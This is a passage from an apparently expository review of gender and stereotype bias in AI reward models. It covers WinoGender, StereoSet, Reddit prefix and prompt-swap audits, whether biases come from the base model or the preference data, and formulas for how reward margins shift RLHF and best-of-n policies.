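Of the five models, ArmoRM-8B is closest to neutral on WinoGender but has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Both results can be true because WinoGender measures whether changing a pronoun changes the score, while StereoSet measures whether the score depends on what a woman or man does.

Alternatively, ArmoRM-8B may prefer "he" for some jobs and "she" for others, so that the preferences cancel out. The model scores "he" higher for about as many occupations as it scores "she" higher, which is consistent with either indifference or a division into male and female jobs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's summary figures don't show whether the occupations where "he" scores higher are the ones people associate with men.

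ArmoRM-8B's margins are about the same size as the numerical noise, and it produces more ties than the other models. So the pronoun probably has very little effect on its score, at least without an instruction. The model's tiny average absolute margin has also been cited as a sign that it is unbiased, but this is weaker evidence because the figure depends on the scale of the model's scores.

Other reward models show a pattern similar to ArmoRM-8B's. Six of the 16 dedicated reward models show no clear preference on WinoGender, and three of those six prefer gender stereotypes on StereoSet. The strength of a model's preference on one test is only weakly related to its strength on the other. The rank correlation is 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, and with 16 models this could easily be chance.

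### Avoiding stereotypes by avoiding the subject

Of the five models, InternLM2-7B has the weakest preference for stereotypes. It scores the counter-stereotypical continuation higher in 59 percent of all pairs, mostly because of the race and religion pairs, where the figure is 67 percent for each. But it also scores an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotypical one in 64 percent of the race pairs and 68 percent of the religion pairs. The other four models strongly prefer the relevant sentence. Eurus-RM-7B scores it higher in 98 percent of the gender pairs.

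A reward model can avoid stereotypes either by detecting them or by giving low scores to any sentence that says something sensitive about a group. A model that does the second would pass the test while rewarding answers that change the subject. InternLM2-7B seems to do this to some extent, since the irrelevant sentence scores highest in exactly the categories where the model avoids stereotypes most.

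That explanation is incomplete, because InternLM2-7B also slightly prefers an irrelevant sentence to a counter-stereotypical one of the same length, choosing it 52 percent of the time. On gender, the model shows little stereotype avoidance. It has no clear preference between the stereotype and its opposite, and it picks the stereotypical sentence over the irrelevant one in 57 percent of pairs.

Other reward models show the same trade-off. Among the 16, those that avoid stereotypes more tend to prefer relevant text less strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The clearest case is OffsetBias-8B, whose developers trained it on data designed to remove common biases from models that judge text. It is almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender and avoids racial and religious stereotypes more than any other high-ranking model, but it scores the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one in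 69 percent of pairs. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model like this could rank relevant answers lower, though Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test this.

When the prompt includes an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B prefers the relevant sentence in 87 percent of pairs, compared with 44 percent without it. It also no longer avoids stereotypes, and prefers them in 55 percent of all pairs. Without the instruction, the model may not have treated the task as continuing a text, so its good score on stereotypes is weak evidence of how it would judge a real answer.

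### Do better reward models have less gender bias?

A higher RewardBench score doesn't predict a smaller gender preference. Across the 24 models with published scores, the rank correlation between the RewardBench score and the size of the WinoGender preference is −0.09, effectively zero. RewardBench is a better guide to other kinds of social judgement, since its scores correlate at 0.80 with average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics.

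Dedicated reward models prefer gender stereotypes whether their benchmark scores are high or low. Among the 13 with published scores, the correlation between benchmark score and stereotype avoidance is 0.18, though with so few models, a moderate relationship in either direction could go unnoticed. The correlation is −0.37 when DPO policies are included, because they mostly have low benchmark scores and little preference on gender stereotypes.

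For race and religion, by contrast, models with higher benchmark scores avoid stereotypes more, with correlations of 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion across all 24 models. A developer who picked a reward model from the top of the leaderboard could therefore expect less racial stereotyping but no improvement on gender. INF-ORM-70B, which has the highest benchmark score at 95.0, still rates the gender stereotype higher in 63 percent of pairs.

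*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found that all the reward models it tested, including ArmoRM-8B, treated groups unequally, but that the best-performing ones tended to be fairer. It compared scores for expert-written research texts from different groups, not for texts that differ only in gender. Its finding doesn't conflict with the lack of a relationship on WinoGender, because a model could treat such groups fairly and still score one pronoun higher.

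### Other languages, images and newer models

WinoGender and StereoSet are both in English. For other languages, the closest evidence comes from machine translation, where automatic scorers rate translations without a human reference translation. Like reward models, these scorers return a number for a text, and developers use them to select training data and choose between candidate translations. However, they measure translation quality rather than how well a chatbot answers a question.

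*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 such scorers, four of which were general-purpose language models prompted to give a rating. It used English sentences that don't reveal a person's gender, each paired with a masculine and a feminine translation by professional translators. In Italian, for instance, "academic" needs either a masculine or a feminine ending. The eight target languages were Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

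Most scorers gave the masculine version a higher score in most languages. The differences are small relative to the scores but can have practical consequences. If a developer used the scorer CometKiwi 23 XXL to keep only Italian translations scoring at least 0.8, the filter would keep 75 percent of the masculine versions and 63 percent of the equally valid feminine ones. Larger versions of some scorers had a stronger masculine preference than smaller ones.

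The scorers also made mistakes when a word such as "her" in the English sentence made the gender clear. CometKiwi 22 failed to give the correct gender the higher score 1.7 times as often for women as for men. Most of the other scorers also made more errors for women. CometKiwi 23 XXL made slightly fewer for women, even though it favoured masculine forms when the gender was unknown.

This direction is consistent, whereas the results for English reward models are divided. Grammar may partly explain the difference. In languages such as Italian and Spanish, the masculine form has traditionally also been used for people of unknown gender, so a scorer could favour it as the conventional translation. Zaranis and colleagues count the two versions as equally good, which is reasonable as a standard of fairness, but the people whose ratings some scorers were trained on may not have seen them that way.

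The results for gender-neutral language also differ from those for Eurus-RM-7B. In German, Italian and Spanish, most of the scorers rated neutral translations below gendered ones. A neutral translation in these languages often requires rephrasing the sentence, while English needs only "they" and sometimes a different verb form, so some of the lower scores may be due to unusual phrasing.

Findings on reward models for image generators fit the stereotype results better. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared the scores of matched images that differed in the person's gender and found some of the largest gaps for occupations with a strong gender stereotype, such as nurse, receptionist and handyman.

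There is little evidence on newer text reward models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tests one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model that tended to score male prompts higher. But that test kept the answer the same, so it doesn't show whether this model also scores answers with "he" higher, as the older Skywork-8B does.

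## Does the score change with the gender of the speaker or the user?

A conversation can reveal someone's gender without changing a word of the advice. The person answering may mention being a woman, or the question may mention a man. If neither fact is relevant to the advice, the score shouldn't change.

### When the speaker states a gender

Kumar and colleagues ran their test of the prefixes "I am a woman." and "I am a man." on reward models trained on data from four Reddit forums, including the legal advice forum. In each pair of replies to the same post, the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. The researchers measured the effect of the prefixes in two ways.

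Auto-influence measures which prefix wins when the rest of the answer is identical. Let w be the share of answers for which the copy with prefix p₁ beats the copy with prefix p₂. Then

auto-influence = | w(p₁, p₂) − 0.5 |

Zero means that neither prefix wins more often, and 0.5 means that one of them always wins.

Cross-influence measures how far the prefixes change the reward model's accuracy at choosing between two different answers. Prefix p₁ goes on the answer people preferred and p₂ on the other one:

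cross-influence = | accuracy(p₁, p₂) − accuracy(no prefixes) |

In the legal-advice reward model, built from Llama 2 7B, the man prefix scored higher than no prefix in 93.0 percent of cases, and the woman prefix did so in 98.8 percent. The woman prefix scored higher than the man prefix in 90.5 percent of cases.

Only the last of these figures cleanly compares genders. "I am black.", "I am hispanic." and "I am white." also scored higher than no prefix in 91 to 99 percent of cases, so this reward model seems to favour almost any statement about who is speaking. The study didn't include a neutral prefix such as "I am left-handed.", which would have shown how much of the effect is unrelated to gender or race.

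The accuracy figures show how much the prefixes matter when the answers differ in quality.

| Prefix on the better answer | Worse answer: none | Worse answer: man | Worse answer: woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 75% | 61% |
| Man | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| Woman | 88% | 85% | 79% |

Accuracy hardly changes when both answers have the same prefix, so the extra words alone don't lower it. The drops come from differences between the prefixes. The largest drop, 18 points, occurs when only the worse answer has the woman prefix. Putting the man prefix there instead lowers accuracy by less than 4 points, even though the reward model scores the man prefix above no prefix almost as reliably as it does the woman prefix. The man prefix's advantage is consistent but small, so it seldom outweighs a real difference between two answers.

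Six other base models trained on the same data also had high auto-influence, averaging between 0.36 and 0.48 over the gender comparisons. Their average cross-influence ranged from 4 to 14 points. These averages include the pairs with matching prefixes, so they understate the worst cases. The average for Llama 2 7B is only 5 points. GPT-J-6B had the highest cross-influence of the seven models, but four of the others had higher auto-influence, so neither measure can be used in place of the other.

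The woman prefix also beat both alternatives on the other Reddit forums in every base model except the smallest, which the researchers left out because it was too inaccurate. On one forum, accuracy fell to 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, when the better answer had the man prefix and the worse one had the woman prefix.

The order changed in reward models trained on Anthropic's data, in which a chatbot wrote the answers. Answers without a prefix scored highest, followed by those with the woman prefix, while those with the man prefix scored the same as the woman prefix or slightly lower. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human self-description looks out of place in a chatbot's answer. A lower score would be reasonable, since a chatbot that claims to be a woman is saying something false. The prefixes still changed accuracy by about 10 percent on average, though by much less on the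 harmlessness data.

### Are the prefixes too unnatural to matter?

Kumar and colleagues defend their artificial prefixes as a way to isolate a cause. They also argue that real chatbots get similar information in other ways, such as from earlier messages, user profiles and the developer's standing instructions.

This argument is only partly convincing, because those sources usually reveal the user's gender in the prompt, while the prefixes state the speaker's gender in the answer. A reward model's scores could change a lot with one and not at all with the other.

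These reward models take both answers in one input, which may also exaggerate the effect because the prefix is the only difference between the two texts. A reward model that scores one answer at a time might be less sensitive to the prefix, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Chatbot research suggests that results from one way of signalling gender may not hold for another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for advice on health, salaries and the law, signalling the user's gender with an explicit label, a first name or an earlier conversation. The right answer never depended on the user's gender. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced clear gender differences in opposite directions. An audit using only one signal would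 have found a different direction from the majority of signals 22.6 percent of the time.

Tonneau and colleagues tested chatbots' answers rather than reward models' scores, but reward models could have the same problem. An explicit label is the cleanest way to vary gender alone, but it is also the least realistic. The Reddit result is therefore strong evidence about how the sentence "I am a woman." affects the score, but weaker evidence about how women's replies are scored in general. It would be more persuasive if the same preference appeared when speakers revealed their gender in passing, for example by mentioning that they were pregnant.

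### When the prompt mentions a woman or a man

In their audit, Demir and colleagues keep the answer the same and change the prompt. An AI model built the prompt pairs from existing requests by swapping a gendered expression or adding a short one where there was none. One pair asks about the role of a "male" or "female" change management executive. Some prompts give the user's gender and others give the gender of a person the user asks about, and the results don't separate these cases.

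The researchers used only invariant pairs, in which the male and female versions of a prompt should get the same advice. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored every answer under both versions. The researchers kept only answers that their gender-swapping rules left unchanged, which excluded any containing words such as "she" or "father". This ensured that the reward model scored the same text both times.

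The male prompt scored higher in 73.8 percent of the comparisons, and its average score was 0.236 points higher. The average size of the difference, ignoring its direction, was 0.437 points. These figures imply that the male prompt led by about 0.46 points when it scored higher, and that the female prompt led by about 0.38 points in the much rarer cases when it did.

The difference also depended on which prompt had produced the answer. Answers written for the male prompt scored 0.379 points higher under that prompt than under the female one. For answers written for the female prompt, the male prompt's advantage was only 0.088. Demir and colleagues explain this with two components: a constant that favours the male prompt whatever the answer, and an own-prompt bonus that an answer gets under the prompt for which it was written. For answers to the male prompt, the two add up. For answers to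 the female prompt, they work against each other:

constant + bonus = 0.379

constant − bonus = 0.088

Adding the equations and halving the result gives a constant of about 0.23. Subtracting them and halving gives a bonus of about 0.15. (The constant is slightly below the overall average of 0.236, probably because slightly more than half of the remaining answers came from male prompts.)

### Why the constant may mean nothing

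In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Preference data therefore can't determine this amount, which is constant for any given prompt.

The proof for the policy is short. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. If π₀ is the starting model, the best policy gives answer y the probability

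π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Adding 0.23 to every score under the male prompt multiplies the exponential by the same factor for every answer. Z(x) grows by that factor too, so the probabilities stay the same.

The constant is arbitrary in that the labels would fit equally well if it favoured women, but that doesn't make it random. The two prompts differ in little more than one word, and the male version scores higher so regularly that the word very probably affects the score. This is not evidence that annotators wanted men to get better answers.

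Constants can still matter when developers compare scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models, including the one in this audit, on 1,512 answers to 378 prompts. They selected the 30 percent of answers with the highest scores. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant, and selected again. With all six models, the second selection had lower human ratings for helpfulness. The drop was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, at 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

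Score differences between prompts therefore carry some useful information, perhaps about which prompts tend to get good answers. That doesn't justify a difference between the male and female versions of the same prompt when the answers are identical. Such a difference could do harm if a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones for training, because the developer would tend to keep more of the answers to prompts that mention men.

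### Why the own-prompt bonus is different

The bonus survives when the constant is removed. Write m and f for the male and female prompts, and M and F for answers written for each. The gap between the two figures in the audit is

[ r(m, M) − r(f, M) ] − [ r(m, F) − r(f, F) ] = 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.291

The same four scores can be rearranged:

[ r(m, M) − r(m, F) ] + [ r(f, F) − r(f, M) ] = 0.291

Each bracket now compares two answers to the same prompt, so the constants cancel. Averaged over the two prompts, the answer written for a prompt scores about 0.15 points (half of 0.291) higher than the answer written for the other prompt. GRPO does respond to score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it rewards the policy for answering women and men differently.

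A score advantage of 0.15 is small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it raises the chance that an answer is preferred over an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 54%. Its effect in GRPO depends on how much the scores within a group vary.

However, the audit may underestimate how much tailoring can raise the score. It excludes answers with gendered words, where tailoring should be most obvious, and the language model that wrote the answers had been fine-tuned on examples that mentioned no people. When Demir and colleagues later trained policies on these scores, the gap between answers written for a prompt and those written for its counterpart grew.

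Excluding gendered answers also makes the constant harder to interpret. An answer about the "female change management executive" that never mentions gender ignores one word of the question. If the reward model penalises this omission for "female" but treats "male" as the default, such answers will score lower under female prompts, while answers that do discuss gender may not. The apparent constant would then vary between answers, and GRPO would respond to that variation. The audit can't rule this out. It also has no prompts without a gender, so it doesn't show whether "male" raises the score or "female" lowers it.

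### Other reward models

The 73.8 percent figure comes from one reward model, and there is little comparable evidence for others. Elle put statements such as "I was born as a female" before survey questions and checked whether the reward models' scores moved closer to that group's opinions. Across 12 traits, including gender, the statements had very little effect. Elle converts scores into percentages, which removes any constant shift in the scores, so the test measures the kind of change that could affect a policy. But the reward models are older, and multiple-choice opinions can't show differences in tone or detail.

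The same change to a prompt can raise one reward model's scores and lower another's. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had three reward models score answers to 127 questions with and without a description of the user's psychological state. Describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised the scores from ArmoRM-8B by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered those from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model by 1.12.

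Harry and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with ArmoRM-8B would learn to prioritise vulnerable users and one trained with the Skywork model would learn the opposite. That doesn't follow, because both shifts could be constant across responses. The Skywork scores also fell by 1.02 standard deviations for a driven, assertive user, so most of the drop for vulnerable users may come from having any description in the prompt. Still, the disagreement between the models is a good reason not to assume that other reward models favour male prompts.

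### Why the two gender results don't conflict

The Reddit reward models favoured women and the Skywork model favoured male prompts. However, the Reddit experiment concerns the gender of the speaker, which appears in the answer, while the prompt audit concerns the gender of the user or someone the user mentions. The reward models and their training data also differ.

Even a single reward model could produce both results. Suppose it gives the same advice these scores:

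| | Answer opens "I am a woman." | Answer opens "I am a man." |
|---|---|---|
| A woman asks | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A man asks | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The woman's answer scores one point higher than the man's, whether a man or a woman asks. Both answers score 0.3 points higher when a man asks than when a woman does. GRPO compares scores only among answers to the same prompt, so it would reward the policy for opening with "I am a woman." but not for treating female and male users differently.

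## Where do the preferences come from?

A reward model starts as a base model and then learns from preference data, so a gender preference could come from either. It could also depend on who labelled the data, or arise by chance, since two training runs on the same data don't produce identical models. Researchers have reached different conclusions about the main cause. Kumar and colleagues blame the preference data, while *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values to the base model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suspect that gender preferences vary from one training run to the next.

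### One dataset, several base models

Kumar and colleagues tested base models before and after turning them into reward models. A base model doesn't return a score, so they showed it a Reddit post with two copies of the same reply, one beginning "I am a woman." and the other "I am a man." The text ended partway through naming the better response, at the word "Response", and the researchers recorded how likely the model was to continue with "1". They then swapped the two copies and compared the probabilities.

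Each base model had its own pattern of preferences, which was consistent across the Reddit forums. On race, for example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, all six base models kept in this analysis favoured the woman prefix. The reward models also became more alike on race, but less so than on gender.

All 24 combinations of six base models and four forums favoured the same prefix, which would hardly ever happen by chance. This is good evidence that training produced the shared direction of the preference. But the base model still affected its strength. On the legal advice data, the average auto-influence of the gender prefixes was lowest for Falcon-7B and highest for Flan-T5-Large.

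The researchers measured the probability of a token before training and a score afterwards, so the patterns can be compared but the sizes cannot. The untrained models were also much worse at picking the better answer, so some of their preferences may be reactions to the wording of the question that would have disappeared with any training.

Kumar and colleagues didn't trace the preference to particular examples, so it is also unclear what the reward models learned from Reddit. Replies from people who describe themselves may get more upvotes, or the prefix may resemble some other feature of popular replies.

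Their results on Anthropic's data complicate the explanation further. Stating a gender lowered the score there instead of raising it, but the woman prefix still scored at least as high as the man prefix. Both datasets may favour women's self-descriptions, or preference training may bring out something the base models share. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What remains of the base model

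*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines values instead of gender. It uses a dictionary in which psychologists sorted words into agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "friendship"). The researchers had ten leading reward models (six built on Llama and four on Gemma) score these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in various wordings.

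On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on prompts for the worst thing, so each family probably doesn't simply score certain words higher whatever the prompt.

The averages of the two families were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), so the families overlap a lot. If the results follow a bell curve, a random result from the higher family beats a random one from the lower family about 61 percent of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

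The same difference exists before any reward training. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words relatively high probabilities and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words, both in their instruction-tuned versions and in the original pretrained ones. To find the words on which two models differ most, the researchers calculated

½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

for every token, where p is the probability that Gemma gives it and q the probability that Llama gives it. The second factor is an implicit reward like the one in DPO. It is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The first factor gives little weight to tokens that neither model would actually produce. As an answer to the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

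These comparisons can't rule out that developers used different preference data for Llama and Gemma. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The data brought the models closer together by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words.

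More data narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma. When the researchers repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference. The source of the data mattered little. However, a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the others remained at 106,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based versions of GRM, another developer's reward model, after more than 630,000 pairs. GRM's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

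### Agency and communion are not genders

Agency and communion are only associated with gender stereotypes, so none of this shows that Llama-based reward models prefer men or that Gemma-based ones prefer women. The dictionary builds on research that found academic recommendation letters described women as more communal and less agentic than men.

If a preference for communion carried over to pronouns, Gemma-based reward models should tend to favour "she". Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested two dedicated reward models built on Gemma 2, and both favoured "he". "She" won 37 percent of the WinoGender pairs with Skywork-Gemma-27B and 28 percent with GRM-Gemma2-2B. BTRM-Qwen2-7B had the strongest preference for "he" among their 16 dedicated reward models, although the Qwen model in the other study had the strongest preference for communion. The two studies used different versions of Qwen, and three reward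 models are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the idea that communion scores predict pronoun scores.

The study of agency and communion is still relevant to gender because it shows that a base model's preferences can survive reward training. A separate test is needed to show whether preferences about gendered words also survive.

### Whose judgements does a reward model learn?

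Preference data records the choices of particular people. If women and men choose differently, a reward model may learn one group's choices better than the other's. Li, Fang and colleagues tested this in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025) using PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot answers and gave details about themselves. For each pair of answers, the researchers checked whether the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the participant had rated higher. They calculated how often this happened in each group, called the agreement rate, and then the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

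The table shows these gaps in percentage points for nine reward models.

| Attribute | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 |

Gender has the smallest typical gap of these attributes. This is partly an artefact, because the gap between the highest and lowest group tends to grow with the number of groups. The study distinguishes about ten religious groups, some of them small, but only three main gender groups. The gender gap may not be between women and men, since non-binary participants could have the highest or lowest rate.

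Four of the nine gender gaps were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The clearest was a 5.6-point gap in a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model. Even these results are less certain than they look, because the test treats all pairs as independent although each participant supplied many of them.

Li and colleagues suggest that gender gaps are small because roughly equal numbers of women and men label preference data. That is plausible but hard to check, since developers seldom document who their labellers are. A simpler possibility is that women and men mostly prefer the same answers, in which case the mix of labellers would make little difference.

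The study also reports that reward models with the same base model but different preference data can treat groups very differently, and gives two models built on Mistral 7B as an example. These two differ on religion, with gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points, but hardly on gender, with gaps of 1.9 and 2.7. The GRM reward models allow the opposite comparison, because their developer used the same data with different base models. The gender gap was 1.1 points in the version built on Llama 3.2 3B and 4.6 in the one built on Gemma 2 2B. For gender, these few models give more reason to suspect the base model than the data.

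In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers. The average reward was −5.47 for the female role, −5.57 for the male role and −6.02 for the non-binary role. The difference of 0.10 between female and male is small compared with the range of 0.90 across religious groups, from −6.33 for non-religious answers to −7.23 for Buddhist ones. The low score for non-binary answers, 0.45 below the male score, is more notable.

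However, these answers reflect GPT-4o's portrayal of each group, and they differ in content as well as perspective. If its answers in the non-binary role were more one-sided or clichéd, a reward model could score them lower for that reason. The result would be more convincing if real non-binary people had written the answers.

In Elle's survey study, the seven reward models agreed more closely on which income, political party and age groups they matched best than on which gender. The average rank correlation between models was 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party, 0.80 for age, 0.43 for gender, 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. The gender figure reflects a six-to-one split between the models. If each model had gone either way at random, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight.

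Agreement between seven models from five developers suggests a common cause, but that cause doesn't have to be the opinions of the people who labelled the data. Elle converts the scores into percentages, so a model that scored all the options about equally would appear closest to whichever group was most evenly divided, even if it had learned nothing about that group.

Both studies measure agreement with people, not a preference for "he" or "she". Labellers' gender could explain a pronoun preference only if women and men also chose differently between answers with gendered words. Public data can't currently show whether they do.

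### Does every training run go its own way?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez observe that their five main reward models don't all favour the same pronoun, although they were trained on partly overlapping data. They conclude that which pronoun a model favours depends mostly on the individual training run, and that preference data doesn't consistently push reward models towards either gender.

Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B provide the best test of this among the models studied, because their training data is closely related. Skywork-8B learned from about 80,000 preference pairs. INF-ORM-70B learned from a dataset derived from those pairs, to which its developer added labels for how much better the preferred answer was. Both are built on Llama 3.1. Yet Skywork-8B strongly favours "he" on WinoGender, while INF-ORM-70B has no clear preference. Very similar data therefore doesn't guarantee a similar gender preference.

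This doesn't show that chance caused the difference, because INF-ORM-70B is also almost nine times as large and was trained on the extra labels. AI2's two 70-billion-parameter reward models also favour opposite pronouns, but they started from different fine-tuned models, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1. If AI2 used the same preference data for both, either the starting model or chance could explain the difference. Attributing a preference to chance would require training the same base model on the same data several times, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez only tested finished models.

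Their suggestion is most plausible for InternLM2-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, where changing the pronoun shifts the score by about as much as numerical noise does. If neither the base model nor the data gives the pronoun much influence, small accidents of training could decide which pronoun scores higher. This explanation fits Skywork-8B less well, because its preference is stronger and extends across most occupations.

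It also can't explain the preference for gender stereotypes, which 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models share. None has the opposite preference. This preference could come from the text that base models learn from, where stereotypes are common, or from people, who may also choose stereotypical answers.

The implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO measures how far training changed the probability of an answer, so any preference already in the starting model cancels out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that these policies mostly cluster near zero on gender stereotypes, as one would expect if dedicated reward models inherit the preference from their base models. This is weak evidence, though, because many of the policies judge text poorly and several even prefer irrelevant sentences to relevant ones.

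For race and religion, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the base model's family predicts stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score does. This could also be a sign of inheritance, but models in the same family often share developers, release dates and preference data as well.

### Do the findings conflict?

The Reddit and WinoGender results are compatible. Kumar and colleagues trained different base models on the same data, and the models came to favour the same prefix. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared reward models that differ in base model, data, size and training method, so there was no reason to expect them to favour the same pronoun. Even if preference data completely determined the pronoun preference, the WinoGender results could be just as divided, because most of the models learned from different data.

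The disagreement between Kumar and colleagues and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* is harder to resolve. Both trained different base models on identical data, but Kumar and colleagues found that the models converged, while the other paper found lasting differences. The amount of data can't be the reason, because each of Kumar and colleagues' Reddit forums supplied on the order of 10,000 preference pairs, far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that it took to bring Llama and Gemma close together on agency and communion in the other paper.

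The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Kumar and colleagues claim that reward models converge on which prefix they favour, but their models still differed in how strongly they favoured it. The other study measured how far apart two models were. It would have found more agreement if it had compared only which kind of word scored highest, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Preference data could therefore push reward models towards the same preference while the base model still affects how strong it is.

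The features also differ. Preference data may quite directly reward or punish a human self-description at the start of an answer, whereas few pairs of chatbot answers depend on whether freedom is better than love. A reward model might rely on its base model where the data provides little guidance. If so, inherited preferences would likely appear in the choice between "he" and "she" in an ambiguous sentence, but nobody has shown this in these studies.

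### Separating the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by training every combination of several base models and several preference datasets, and repeating each combination with new random seeds. The seed determines accidental details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of new parameters. Each reward model's WinoGender log-odds could then be written as

log-odds = average + base effect + dataset effect + combination effect + run effect

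The base effect is what reward models built on the same base model share, whatever dataset they were trained on, and the dataset effect is what reward models trained on the same dataset share, whatever their base model. The combination effect covers cases in which a dataset pushes one base model towards "she" and another towards "he". The run effect is the difference between reward models that differ only in their random seed. If Ghazaryan and Dönmez are right, the run effect should be the largest of the four.

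Training every combination of four base models, four datasets and five seeds would take 80 runs, which is feasible with models of 2 or 3 billion parameters, the size used in the experiments on agency and communion. Those experiments and the Reddit ones already combine several base models with several datasets, so the main additions would be repeated seeds and tests of pronouns and stereotypes. Each test should use more than one prompt template, because an instruction alone can change the WinoGender results considerably.

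If the dataset effect is large, researchers could swap the gendered words throughout one dataset and train again. A preference that came from those words should then reverse, while one inherited from the base model should stay the same.

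## How could a reward model's preference reach the trained model?

A reward model's gender preference reaches the policy only if training turns a difference in score into a difference in how often the policy writes each text. In an idealised version of RLHF, a formula gives the size of this effect. Real training differs from this version in ways that mostly shrink the effect, though some can enlarge it.

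### What the formula predicts

The RLHF penalty for moving the policy π away from the starting model π₀ is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers, multiplied by the strength β. For each prompt, training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

At the maximum, this quantity is the same for every answer, because otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability towards the answers where it is higher. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives the best policy introduced earlier, here without the normalising factor Z(x):

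π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Now take two answers that differ only in the pronoun, and let the margin be the score of the "she" version minus the score of the "he" version. Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant:

π(she) / π(he) = π₀(she) / π₀(he) · exp( margin / β )

If the starting model writes both versions equally often and the margin and β are both 0.1, the odds of "she" become e¹ = 2.72 to 1, so the policy writes "she" 73 percent of the time. Halving β to 0.05 squares these odds and raises the share to 88 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same margin means that only 52.5 percent of people would choose the "she" version.

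β has no meaning apart from the scale of the scores. At β = 0.1, ArmoRM-8B's typical occupation margin of 0.002 would move an even split to 50.5 percent, while Eurus-RM-7B's 26.975 would make one pronoun all but certain. But a developer who multiplied all of a reward model's scores by ten could multiply β by ten and get exactly the same policy.

In practice β can be very small. The DPO models studied in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) were trained with β = 0.1, and Demir and colleagues used 0.001 with GRPO. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak penalty tends to make the ideal policy concentrate on a single kind of answer. With β = 0.001, a margin of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, so the ideal policy would almost never write "he".

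### Best-of-n and differences in quality

Best-of-n sampling needs no β. If the starting model writes "she" and "he" equally often, the answers are otherwise equally good and the reward model scores "she" higher, the user gets "he" only when all n answers contain it. The probability of "she" is therefore

1 − 0.5ⁿ

which is 75 percent for two answers and 94 percent for four. The size of the margin makes no difference here. A lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 1.

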